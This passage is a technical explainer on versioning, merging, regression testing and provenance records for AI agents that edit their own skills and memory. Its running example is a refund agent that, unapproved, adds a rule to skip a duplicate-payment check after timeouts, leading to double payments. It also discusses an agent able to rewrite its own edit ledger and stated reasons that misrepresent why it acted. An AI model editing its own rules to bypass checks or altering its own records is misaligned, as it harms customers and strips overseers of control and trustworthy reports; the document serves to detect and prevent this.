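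They therefore recommend Git for its auditability rather than for accuracy. They could search the whole history for leaked test answers, and found none, and could compare a failed chain of reasoning with a successful one line by line. A write took about 15 milliseconds and a read about 48, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Their complete system scored 47% on the science test, against 33% for a single call to the model, but it had up to 600 seconds per question and the single call had 60. They credit the gain to that extra computation and to the way the system argued for each multiple-choice option.

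The study covers small open models and short lessons or worked examples, so stronger models with fuller records might benefit more. It also provides little evidence about rules, since an agent can fail to learn a method from a solved problem and still obey an instruction to "continue", as the experiments on added rules showed. Refund requests are often nearly identical, and the study found that memory helps with this kind of recurring work.

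### What the diff of the refund line leaves out

If the shop keeps its skill in Git, a reviewer who asks for the difference between the two versions sees this:

```
diff --git a/refund-request/SKILL.md b/refund-request/SKILL.md
index 4c1e0a7..9d2b6f3 100644
--- a/refund-request/SKILL.md
+++ b/refund-request/SKILL.md
@@ -12,3 +12,4 @@ Procedure
 
 Pitfalls
 - Orders older than 30 days need a manager's approval.
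+- If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue.
```

The second line gives shortened hashes of the old and new text. The line with the @ signs shows that three lines starting at line 12 have become four. By default Git prints three unchanged lines on each side of an edit. Here they include a blank line, a heading and a rule about old orders. Steps 2 and 3 of the procedure, which determine what "continue" leads to, are on lines 9 and 10, so they don't appear. A reviewer can ask for more surrounding lines, and it makes sense to display all of a file this short.

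Even the whole file does not mention the outage or the agent's old habit of passing timeouts to a colleague. Copying the skill can also lose the diff. If the shop copies only the text file to its wholesale agent on Wednesday, the timeout line appears in the first version in the new repository, so that agent's history never shows it as a change.

### Two agents editing one skill

Suppose one agent answers refund requests by chat and another by email, and both read the same version of the skill. The chat agent adds the timeout line at the end, and the email agent adds "Refund gift-card orders as store credit" in the same place. If the skill store accepts every save, the later save erases the line added by the earlier one.

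Git handles this with a *three-way merge*. Each agent works on its own copy, and Git compares both copies with their common ancestor, the last version they shared. Here both agents added a line at the same point, so Git reports a conflict, and whoever is merging has to resolve it. If the email agent had changed step 4 instead, Git would have combined the two edits automatically.

The merge depends on knowing the ancestor, because otherwise a line that appears in only one copy could have been added to that copy or deleted from the other. *Managing AI agent skills at scale* (2026), a practitioner's account, therefore recommends storing the source commit with every installed copy of a skill.

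Agents resolve conflicts poorly when one of the edits is their own. According to Nous Research's documentation for Hermes, they tend to either overwrite the other agent's work or abandon their own. The documentation offers a skill for a neutral agent that receives both diffs and the purpose of each. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes agents at the database company Chroma that jointly maintained a wiki. He examined eight conflicts from an early version that used Git. In seven, the agent gave up on its edit, and in the eighth it correctly saw that its update was unnecessary.

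Eight cases is a small sample, and Chroma sells the system that replaced Git. In that system, an agent locks a page when it first reads it, so no other agent can edit the page in the meantime. If the system interrupts an agent, it keeps the pages the agent has already finished. For a wiki, this avoids redoing substantial work, and Escriva reports that the resulting inconsistencies appeared harmless. Keeping partial work would be riskier when an agent is moving a rule from one file to another, because an interruption between the two writes could leave the rule in both files or in neither.

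### Rewrites that change every line

Agents' memories become disorganized with use, and some systems tidy them automatically. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a "defragmentation" skill that makes a backup, then has a second agent split large files, merge duplicates and arrange everything in 15 to 25 files. A text diff of the memory before and after may show nearly every line as deleted and added again, even if the agent has learned nothing new.

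A reviewer can easily miss a change in meaning in such a diff. For example, the tidying agent might shorten "Orders older than 30 days need a manager's approval" to "Get approval for older orders". This removes both the 30-day threshold and the requirement that a manager approve, but the reviewer sees only one reworded line among hundreds. Escriva points out that line-by-line comparison suits code because a line usually corresponds to a unit of the program and most edits are local, whereas agents summarize, reorganize and retract prose.

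Git can compare text word by word and mark moved blocks, which helps with reordering but not with paraphrase. Teams can also commit tidying separately from new lessons, so that reviewers know which diffs should leave behavior unchanged. They can then measure the difference in behavior before and after tidying, which should be close to zero. Anthropic's consolidation process, "dreaming", makes this comparison easier because it writes the tidied notes to a new store and leaves the original intact. But each store has its own version history, so the new store's history begins with the tidied text.

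### Memory stored as vectors

Many memory systems find relevant notes by *embedding* them, which means converting each text into a list of hundreds of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A program can subtract one vector from another, but a reviewer who sees that the 212th number fell from 0.031 to 0.027 cannot tell what the agent has learned.

Systems usually keep the text as the official record and treat the vectors as an index that a program can rebuild from it. Google's Memory Bank offers similarity search, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, and its saved revisions are readable text. When the service merges a new fact into an old memory, the revision also includes the new information from before the merge, so a reviewer can see what a conversation contributed. Letta's agents find their notes with ordinary file search,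 and owners who want search by meaning can add an index over the same files.

Versioning the text still misses changes to the index. If the shop switches to a different embedding model, a search for "payment check failed" may return different notes, although no note has changed. The text diff will be empty even if the behavioral diff is large, so a full version of this kind of memory has to include the embedding model's name and settings.

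### Merging two sound skills into a contradictory one

A clean merge can still produce a skill that contradicts itself. Suppose the chat agent's skill contains the line "If the duplicate-payment check times out, pass the case to a colleague." The email agent has no colleague on duty, so its skill has it retry the check every hour, and a later section contains the line "Never pass refund cases to a colleague." Each skill works on its own. Someone then merges them, keeping the chat agent's rule for timeouts and the email agent's other rules. At the next timeout, the merged skill both requires the agent to pass the case on and forbids it.

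Git can detect some contradictions between lessons if each topic has its own file. Shekar and colleagues had two processes collect placeholder lessons in separate copies of a repository, then added five lessons that contradicted each other and merged the copies. Git reported all five as conflicts, while simply joining the two sets of lessons kept every contradiction without warning. Git caught them only because the opposing lessons were in the same file. When the researchers named each file after a hash of its contents, contradictory lessons could be merged unnoticed. Even with one file per topic, Git would miss the contradiction between the shop's two lines if one were filed under timeouts and the other under staffing.

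Finding this kind of contradiction requires a check that considers meaning. The skill-git tool has a command that audits a skill for conflicting rules, and its merge command asks the owner to settle conflicts before it writes anything. The shop can also test the merged skill by forcing a timeout, as it could have done with the refund line. Tests inherited from the two original skills may not be enough, because each set would pass a different response to the timeout.

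## Versioning prompts, models and settings together in deployed systems

Suppose an engineer shortens the agent's wait for the duplicate-payment check from ten seconds to two, while the refund skill, including its timeout line, stays the same. The check starts timing out for one request in ten instead of one in fifty, so the agent skips it about 20 times a day instead of four. The skill's version number and edit history are unchanged.

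An agent's behavior depends on more than the text that a version number identifies. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as a combination of a prompt, tools, a model with its version and sampling settings, and the program logic that runs the loop. An agent that keeps skills and memory also depends on those files and any data it looks up. Together these parts form a *release bundle*.

A skill and the agent's configuration often change together. Wang and colleagues found that 23.0% of commits revising a skill also changed a file that configures the agent, such as its standing instructions, compared with 18.5% of other commits of similar size in the same repositories. Workato, a platform that connects business applications, adds an entry to a skill's version history when a connected application changes its data format, even if nobody has edited the skill, according to its *Skill version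 management*.

A new model can also make old parts of the bundle obsolete. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the company had added resets to the software around its agents to compensate for one model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved that way, so the resets only added overhead. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends retesting prompts whenever the model changes and recording what each prompt version is compatible with.

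### A sample release manifest

A *release manifest* is a file that lists every part of the bundle with its exact version. The shop's might look like this:

```
release: refund-agent 42
previous_release: refund-agent 41
model:
  id: claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929
  temperature: 0.2
system_prompt: version 17
skills:
  refund-request: 4c1e0a7
tools:
  duplicate_payment_check: version 3
  issue_refund: version 8
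settings:
  duplicate_check_timeout_seconds: 10
memory: snapshot 2026-10-05
retrieved_data:
  refund_policy: snapshot 2026-10-01
  embedding_model: version 2
tests: refund-suite version 12
```

The entry for the skill is the short hash of its text before the agent added the timeout line. With this file, the engineer's change from ten seconds to two would have required release 43, and anyone investigating the extra double payments could have compared the two manifests. The date in the model's identifier matters because an undated name that always pointed to the newest model would let the model change without a new release. The shop doesn't control some things, such as the payment provider's servers, so it can only log what the agent received from them in each session.

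According to AWS's *Configuration bundles*, a bundle on Amazon's cloud platform is an unchangeable snapshot of prompts, model identifiers, tool descriptions and other settings, and each version records its predecessor. But storing a bundle doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. In sample code from AWS, a request without a reference to a bundle gets a hard-coded default prompt and model.

A developer who configures one of Anthropic's hosted agents can omit the version of any skill, and Anthropic then uses the latest one. Memory has its own version history, separate from the agent's configuration. Two sessions can therefore run the same version of an agent with different skills and different memories.

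### Registries, labels and pinned versions

*LLMOps* (large language model operations) adapts software release practices to language-model applications. A central tool is the *prompt registry*, a server that stores prompt versions outside the application's code. In the Langfuse registry, every save creates an unchangeable version, and the model's name and parameters can be stored in the same record as the prompt. A label such as "staging" or "production" points to one version. The application fetches the version labeled "production", so moving the label deploys a different prompt. Running applications pick up the change within 60 seconds by default.

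Teams usually keep separate installations of the same system, called environments: one for experiments, one for testing that resembles production (staging), and one for serving customers (production). LangChain's *Manage prompts* describes moving prompt commits through staging and production, with named owners who control the move. *Cortex Agent versioning*, from the data platform Snowflake, explains that committing an agent's live version turns it into a numbered version that can't be changed.

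These tools make changes quick, so people can skip the review that a code deployment used to require. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) demonstrates this with one of Anthropic's hosted agents, which sorts customer-support tickets. Each update creates a new version, anyone with an access key to the workspace can make one, and there is no built-in approval step. A program that requests the agent only by name gets the newest version in its next session. The tutorial recommends pinning production to an exact version and having the team review any change to that number, so that people can create new versions without affecting customers.

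Registries offer similar protection for labels. In Langfuse, an administrator can protect the "production" label so that ordinary members cannot move it. Langfuse recommends treating each prompt change as a deployment, with automatic tests that block the change if scores fall, but teams have to assemble any approval workflow themselves.

Public skills often have few safeguards of this kind. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits from GitHub, covering September 2025 to April 2026. Only 35.2% of the skills included steps for verifying a result, and 49.6% explained how to recover from a failure. Edits came in bursts, with 83.1% following the previous edit within a week. The sample excludes skills with three or fewer commits, so it leans toward skills that people maintain.

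Huang and colleagues also checked whether edits achieved their purpose. Among 876 commits meant to improve security, one scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of them and more after 12.5%. Another reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. These figures show why the researchers want tests that run the skill, since a commit message only describes what the edit was meant to do. The figures don't prove that the edits failed, because scanners can miss real improvements.

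### How many runs it takes to notice a regression

A *regression test* is a fixed set of tasks that a team runs on each new version to see whether anything got worse. Because an agent's results vary between runs, Bhardwaj proposes adding "inconclusive" to the verdicts of pass and fail, for when there are too few runs to tell.

An example in Nowicki's tutorial shows why the third verdict is useful. A product manager adds a rule sending every ticket that mentions API usage to the platform team. Billing tickets often mention usage too, and the agent's score on them falls from 4 out of 5 to 2 out of 5, which the tutorial flags as a regression. If the two versions were equally good and six of the ten answers were correct, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The regression is still believable, mainly because it is easy to see how the rule would misdirect billing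 tickets.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the fall. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for two versions tested on separate tasks, reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives 5% significance, which means that the test wrongly reports a difference between equally good versions 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that it detects a real fall of the stated size four times out of five. For a fall from 90% to 85%:

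- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85
- 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175
- 0.05² = 0.0025
- n ≈ 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 683

The team needs about 680 runs of each version, or nearly 1,370 in total.

A *paired test* needs fewer runs because it gives both versions the same tasks, which removes much of the variation in task difficulty from the comparison. In the formula, pairing subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)] from the part in square brackets, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the bracket falls from 0.2175 to about 0.110, and the team needs 347 tasks, or about 690 runs in total.

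Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15. The saving is smaller for an agent whose result on the same task varies a lot between runs, because that lowers the correlation. The same formula shows how fast the cost grows as the fall gets smaller:

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version, separate tasks | Runs per version, paired tasks (ρ = 0.5) |
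|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 350 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 | 7,400 |

A tester who knows what to look for needs far fewer requests. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact paired test at 5% significance needs at least six tasks on which the versions differ, all in the same direction. Six forced timeouts would be enough to test the refund line if the same version did better on all six. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. But those six requests would not show whether the edit had also made the agent worse at other things, such as handling declined cards.

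### What this means for an agent that edits itself daily

If the refund agent changes its files every day, a nightly paired test that can detect a five-point fall in its success rate takes about 690 runs, more than three times the 200 requests customers send each day. That's about 250,000 runs a year. Even if no edit ever changed the success rate, about 18 of the 365 comparisons would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

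Small losses are harder to detect. Ten edits that each lower success by half a point take the agent from 90% to 85%, but detecting a single half-point drop on separate tasks takes about 58,000 runs per version. If the shop compares each night's version only with the previous night's, it will probably miss the whole decline. It should therefore also compare the current agent with a fixed older release, such as last month's, which it can do only if it can still run every part of that release.

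In Bhardwaj's example, a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, at $5 to $15 a run. His own experiments needed 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. In those experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj was evaluating a tool he had developed. The agent scenarios were also short, so longer tasks may not show the same saving.

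*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise the software around them, then scored the results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. The change in score varied so much among 27 independent lines of revision that the study could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.4 points or more. Evaluating every saved version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more and might still not have made smaller changes detectable, because much of the variation may come from differences between the lines of revision.

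### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Pinned versions and tests protect a system only if changes can't bypass them. On May 14, 2025, two months before its antisemitic posts, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that lacks good evidence. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which attributes the remarks to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI acknowledged that the change, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had bypassed its code review process for prompts.

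xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for another controversy in February.

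xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the sentences the company blamed for the antisemitic posts in July was missing from the history of published prompts. He concluded that xAI's manual publishing process was inadequate and recommended updating the repository automatically at each deployment. The July instructions had entered through a change to code that feeds the bot, so reviewing the published prompt file could not have caught them. A hash of the complete prompt, taken when the model receives it, would have changed whichever file the text came from.

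### When the installed copy moves ahead of the repository

In normal release practice, people edit files in a repository and production receives copies. A self-editing agent changes the production copy directly. The shop's manifest for release 42 lists the refund skill as 4c1e0a7, but after Tuesday's conversation the file on the agent's machine has the hash 9d2b6f3, though nobody has made a new release or moved a label. This mismatch between the installed copy and its source is called *drift*. If the shop's next deployment copies the skill from the repository, it will erase the timeout line before anyone has looked at it, and it would erase a useful lesson in the same way.

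In *Managing AI agent skills at scale*, software executive Rajiv Pant describes a case of drift. Five days after he published 22 skills, the installed copy of his morning-checklist skill and the copy in its repository had been improved in different ways. The installed copy had new steps for logging in to Slack and handling long threads, while the repository copy had a reorganized evening checklist and a new dependency check. His installation script detected the difference, printed a warning, and overwrote the installed copy.

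Pant reorganized his skills into three repositories: one public, one private, and one shared with his team. Public skills may depend only on other public skills. Private and shared skills may also depend on public ones, but a private skill may not depend on a shared one, or the reverse. Otherwise a private skill could stop working when he left the team, and a shared skill that used one of his private skills would fail for every colleague. When he listed the dependencies of all 38 skills, he found two private skills that used public ones without declaring it.

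Each installed copy now includes a small file that records its repository, path and source commit, so an agent can use that commit as the common ancestor in a three-way merge. The agent must show real conflicts to a person. User-specific settings, such as file paths, go in a table near the top of the skill, and the merge instructions require the agent to preserve them. Pant, who last checked his guidance in October 2026, now recommends making improvements in the repository first, then reinstalling the skill and checking the installed copy against the source.

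Pant expects agents to resolve most drift without human help because changes to a method usually add to it. This is one practitioner's experience with skills he refines himself, and he reports no measured error rate. The refund line only adds to its file and conflicts with no other line there, so a merge that follows this rule would keep it and carry it into the repository, and every agent that installs the skill would then receive it.

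Another way to prevent drift is to make the agent write its skill edits to the repository instead of the live copy. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, does this for agents working on its contributor site. Its *Skill Improvement Mandate* requires an agent to put any skill update in the same pull request (a proposal to merge changes) as the work that prompted it. This suits coding agents, whose work is already a change to a repository. The refund agent's work is a conversation with a customer, so the shop would have to give it a separate way to propose edits. The shop would also have to make the installed skill read-only, or the agent could still change the live copy.

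Corrections can also be slow to reach installed copies of a skill. Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge* recommends that the owner of a policy approve changes to the skill that applies it. Companies can distribute such skills as plugins, but automatic updates are off by default for plugin collections they host themselves. If the shop removed the timeout line from its repository, an agent with an older installed copy could keep skipping the check.

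Drift is less of a problem when an agent proposes a change for release. Wang and colleagues found an AI agent's or bot's signature on 37.6% of commits that revised a skill, close to the 40.5% for other commits in the same repositories. AWS's *AgentCore optimization* describes a service that reads records of an agent's sessions and drafts a prompt intended to improve on the current one. Developers can then test the two against each other on a share of live traffic. In both cases, the new text can get a version number before it reaches customers.

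The refund agent, by contrast, both writes its skill and runs it in production, so permissions that separate those roles don't constrain it. If it uses the same access key to answer customers and to update its configuration, pinning a version offers no protection unless another account controls the pin. The shop could give the agent's account a role that cannot move the "production" label, but the agent could still edit a skill file in its own workspace. To detect such edits, the shop can compute the skill's hash at the start of each session and compare it with the manifest. On Tuesday evening, the hash would have been 9d2b6f3 instead of the 4c1e0a7 listed for release 42.

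## Records of what caused each self-edit

From the changed hash, the shop can tell that its refund skill no longer matches release 42, but not where the new line came from. For that it needs a *provenance record*, which shows who or what made an edit, when, in which episode and from which inputs. An episode is one run or conversation from which an agent draws a lesson. A complete record answers four separate questions. For the timeout line, the answers are:

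- **Who wrote the text?** The refund agent, running under release 42.
- **Which episode prompted it?** One chat with a customer on Tuesday afternoon.
- **Which inputs did it rely on?** Perhaps the three timeouts, the customer's messages and the old skill, all of which were in the agent's context.
- **Who allowed it?** No person did. A default setting lets the agent write to its own skills.

The answers can vary independently. If an employee had approved the line, only the last answer would be different. A record for this edit might look like this:

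```
edit:          refund-request/SKILL.md, 4c1e0a7 -> 9d2b6f3
time:          2026-10-06 15:12
writer:        refund agent, release 42
episode:       chat session 0611
inputs:
  - skill refund-request, version 4c1e0a7
  - duplicate_payment_check: 3 calls, all timed out
  - customer messages 1 to 4
allowed_by:    default setting (no approval required)
stated_reason: "The check is slow and customers should not have to wait."
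```

The program that runs the agent can fill in every field except the stated reason, which has to come from the agent.

### The Hermes ledger

Hermes has a background process, the curator, that archives unused skills and can merge overlapping ones. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, every change to a skill through Hermes's own tools adds an entry to a ledger, whether the curator, the agent or the owner made it. Each entry has four main parts:

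| Field | Contents | Entry for the timeout line |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | `curator`, `agent` or `user` | `agent` |
| Action | One of ten, such as create, patch, archive or delete | `patch` |
| Evidence | The session identifier, when available; for a deletion, also the skill that absorbed the deleted one, if any | Chat session 0611, if available |
| Before and after | The path and hash of each affected file | The hashes of the old and new skill |

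Hermes also stores the file contents for each hash, so the owner can read the exact text before and after an edit and undo that edit alone. The documented fields don't include the inputs or the person who allowed the change. The actor field has the value `agent` whether a user dictated the rule or the agent thought of it itself.

Nous Research describes the ledger as "telemetry, never a gate", so an edit still takes effect if Hermes fails to record it, leaving a gap in the history. An owner can find some gaps by checking whether each entry's "after" hash matches the "before" hash of the next entry for the same file. A mismatch means that an entry is missing or that someone changed the file outside Hermes's tools, for example in a text editor.

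Hermes also trims the ledger once it grows past 5 MB, first removing redundant information and then, if necessary, dropping the oldest entries. Owners can turn this limit off, which makes sense for edits like the refund line, whose harm may take months to show up.

### Why `created_by` does not identify the author

Hermes stores a `created_by` field for each skill, but Nous Research warns that it is "a policy flag, not a provenance claim". The value `agent` means that the curator may archive the skill or merge it with others. Hermes sets this value when its background review creates a skill. A skill that the agent writes during a conversation gets the value `learn`, because Nous Research treats it as the user's. A skill that the owner wrote by hand has no value, but the owner can run a command that hands it over to the curator and sets the field to `agent`.

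The `created_by` field also doesn't reflect later edits. The background review can patch any skill, including a handwritten one. If an employee wrote the shop's refund skill and the agent later added its timeout line, `created_by` would still be empty, and only the ledger would record the agent's edit.

Nous Research also warns that provenance is "declared, never inferred". Some skills are older than the provenance field, and their records don't identify the author. Hermes could guess that an agent wrote a skill if the agent has patched it thousands of times, but the patches prove only that the agent maintains it. A wrong guess could lead the curator to archive a skill that a person wrote, so the owner has to hand skills over explicitly.

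When OpenClaw moves skill proposals from earlier releases into its current database, it infers each proposal's owner from stored metadata or from the workspace, if that has only one owner. If the evidence is ambiguous, it leaves the proposal where it is and marks it stale.

### General standards and newer proposals

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model of provenance. It describes origins in terms of *entities* (things, such as a file), *activities* (events that use and produce entities) and *agents* (people, organizations or software that bear some responsibility). In these terms, Tuesday's chat was an activity that used the old skill and generated the new one. The refund agent acted on behalf of the shop, which W3C calls delegation, and the shop keeps some responsibility for the result.

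W3C also distinguishes using something from deriving something else from it. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, people would not normally say that the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, the customer's messages were in the agent's context when it wrote the timeout line, but this doesn't show that they influenced the line. The model provides a way to record derivation but doesn't specify how to establish it.

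Software companies use a stricter type of record, the *attestation*, which is a signed statement about how someone produced a file. SLSA, a specification for supply-chain security, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how someone produced a piece of software. Its format covers the finished file, the build's parameters and dependencies, and the system that ran the build. A separate draft format, SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, records which platform admitted an outside component and which policy checks the platform applied. These records suit software builds, which run fixed steps on listed inputs. An agent doesn't follow fixed steps, and it might write a different line, or none, from the same inputs.

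*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to include AI agents' prompts, model calls, responses and tools. The model is meant for agent workflows in general, but the paper's example is a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer, in which an agent chooses settings layer by layer and each decision influences the next. A user can trace a bad decision back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, then forward to the layers it affected. The evaluation demonstrates such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but doesn't measure how often they find the right cause. The model has room for version information, but the first implementation records only the agent's name and identifier, so its records would not show which version of a skill was active in a self-editing agent.

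*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a record to every entry in an agent's memory. The record contains the writer's identity, hashes of the source data and of the prompt context, a list of parent entries with weights, and a digital signature. The signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the entry came from, so the refund agent's signature on the timeout line would be valid whatever the line's source.

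| Record | Who wrote it | Which episode | Which inputs | Who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes ledger | Type of actor | Session, when available | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| W3C's model | The responsible agent | The activity that produced it | Links for use and derivation | Delegation, but not approval of a particular edit |
| SLSA's provenance format | The build system | The build run | Parameters and dependencies | Only in the separate dependency format |
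| Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage | Signed identity | Hash of the prompt context | Weighted parent entries | Not recorded |

A record is also only as trustworthy as its storage. The Hermes ledger is a file in the skills folder, so an agent whose file tools can write there could change its own history. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents' behavior. The descriptions of the tracing and provenance systems it compares don't mention any protection against later tampering. MemLineage protects its log with a hash for the whole log, which would change if any old entry were changed. A deletion adds a marker and leaves the original entry in place.

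### Tracing the refund line backward and forward

Suppose the shop copies the refund skill to its wholesale agent on Wednesday. On Thursday, an employee merges the chat agent's skill with the email agent's. On Friday, the email agent uses the merged skill, the duplicate check times out, and the shop pays a customer twice. If the shop has recorded each step, its provenance graph contains these links:

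```
skill 9d2b6f3 (chat agent)
    from: skill 4c1e0a7, 3 timeouts, customer messages
    by:   chat session 0611, Tuesday

skill 9d2b6f3 (wholesale agent)
    from: skill 9d2b6f3 (chat agent)
    by:   file copy, Wednesday

skill e07a5c2 (merged)
    from: skill 9d2b6f3 (chat agent), skill 51b8d3f (email agent)
    by:   merge, Thursday

refund R-2291 (paid twice)
    from: skill e07a5c2, 1 timeout
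    by:   email session 0702, Friday
```

A *backward query* starts with a result and follows the links to its origins. An employee investigating refund R-2291 finds the line about timeouts in the merged skill and wants to know why it is there. Only one of the merge's two parents, 9d2b6f3, contains the line. The parent of 9d2b6f3, 4c1e0a7, doesn't, so 9d2b6f3 added the line during chat session 0611. That session's inputs include three timeouts in a row, which the payment provider's status page for that afternoon would explain. Without the recorded merge, the employee would have to guess which agent's history to search.

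A *forward query* starts with a cause and finds everything that depends on it. Starting from session 0611, it finds the chat agent's skill, the wholesale copy, the merged skill and the refund. The shop needs this list to undo the damage, since restoring the chat agent's skill would leave the other copies in place. The wholesale copy is easy to find even without a record of the copying, because identical files have the same hash. The merged skill has a new hash, so a hash search would miss it.

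Starting from the episode can also uncover edits that a search for the line's wording would miss. In the same session, the agent might have saved a memory note that the payment provider is unreliable, which shares no words with the timeout line but has the same origin. Anthropic's developer console supports part of this search by listing memory updates among a session's events.

Some dependencies leave no link. A week later, the email agent might read the merged skill and write a new note that customers shouldn't have to wait for payment checks, which spreads the idea without anyone copying or merging anything. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how common this is in memory systems, where a model writes new memories after reading old ones. In one test, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and the store can't track how information passes from one text to another.

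One remedy is to treat everything in the agent's context as a possible parent of whatever it writes. This is MemLineage's simplest method, but it records far too many parents. Every note from every refund conversation would be traced to the outage, because the agent loads the refund skill each time. MemLineage can also use a second model to score how strongly each parent influenced the new text, or rely on the agent model's attention values if its operator can access them. *LMLineage* (2026) estimates how much each source contributed to individual sentences. In one recorded OpenClaw session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge.

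Even without such estimates, simple records can reveal useful patterns. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) had an agent build up skills for desktop programs and saved each accepted edit as a Git commit linked to the task that contributed to it. For the image editor GIMP, the links showed that the agent retrieved skills produced from one task while working on others. They also showed that the system repeatedly edited skills after a task failed, but the task kept failing. These patterns would have been hard to spot by reviewing each commit alone.

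### A lesson drawn from many episodes

Some systems combine lessons from many runs, so an edit may have no single cause. *Trace2Skill* (2026) proposes changes based on many recorded runs in parallel, then consolidates them into one skill. Suppose thirty customers asked for refunds during the outage, and each conversation produced the lesson "continue after a timeout". A backward query from the combined line would return all thirty conversations. The agent would probably have written the same line even if any one of them had gone differently.

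*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed IBM system that merges lessons from past runs into guidelines and keeps a *support* count of how many lessons went into each one. For one model, it extracted 290 lessons from 147 runs and merged them into 191 guidelines. An early version of the merging step copied only a fixed list of fields, so it silently dropped the support counts and a label that another team relied on. Another version counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice in one merge. The system now checks that the counts add up to the original number of lessons.

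A high count doesn't make a lesson correct. One well-supported IBM guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. For the refund line, a support count of 30 would be even more misleading, because all thirty lessons came from one outage. The record should include the time of each episode so that a reviewer can see they all happened on the same afternoon.

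### The agent's stated reason

The sample record gives the agent's reason for the edit as "The check is slow and customers should not have to wait." Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent tracing, call such a statement *declared* provenance and consider it the weakest kind. They contrast it with *instrumented* provenance, which the surrounding program records as events happen, and *inferred* provenance, which a person or model assigns afterwards. A model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. (Nous Research uses "declared" differently, for an owner's explicit decision about who may manage a skill.)

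The stated reason is still worth keeping, as a lead to check against the logs. In Hu and colleagues' system, the logs override the model's summary of a run. If the summary mentions a skill that the log does not show, the system deletes the mention, and if the summary omits a skill that the agent loaded, the system adds it. This can correct a false account of what the agent read, but not of why it acted, because the log does not record the agent's reasons.

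### Private data in the record

The fullest record of an episode is its transcript, which for a refund may include a name, an address and payment details. Keeping the transcript behind every self-edit forever would also keep customers' personal data forever. Deleting a conversation may not remove its content from the records. *Forget the Lineage* reports that mem0 2.2.1, a widely used kind of memory layer, wrote the old text of deleted memories into its history table.

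Provenance also makes thorough deletion possible. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include every message derived from the deleted content, and finding those messages requires a forward query. The shop could keep the session identifier, payment check results and hashes in the permanent record, and store the transcript separately for a limited time. After the transcript expires, a backward query can still reach the three timeouts, but employees can no longer read what the customer wrote.

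### What only a rerun can establish

A complete log can rule out a cause. In W3C's model, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so a customer message that arrived after the edit cannot have prompted it. A log can also prove which version of a skill the agent loaded and what the check returned, but not that any of these inputs caused the edit. Hu and colleagues say their own logs establish what the agent retrieved, "not its effect on execution".

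To test for a cause, the shop has to run the episode again without the suspected input. It would restore release 42 with the old skill, replay the recorded messages and tool results, and count how often the agent adds the line. Suppose it gets these results:

| What the agent receives | Runs in which it adds the timeout line |
|---|---|
| The original episode | 14 of 20 |
| The same messages, but the check answers in time | 0 of 20 |
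| The same timeouts, but no complaints about waiting | 13 of 20 |

The timeouts were clearly necessary for the edit. The complaints made little or no difference, even though the agent's stated reason was about waiting customers. However, 20 runs are too few to rule out a small effect from the complaints.

A single rerun would prove little. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, even though they used settings meant to make runs comparable. The test also works only if the shop still has the old model, the old skill and the full transcript, so if it deletes transcripts after 30 days to protect its customers, it has 30 days to run the test.

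## Approval before a self-edit takes effect
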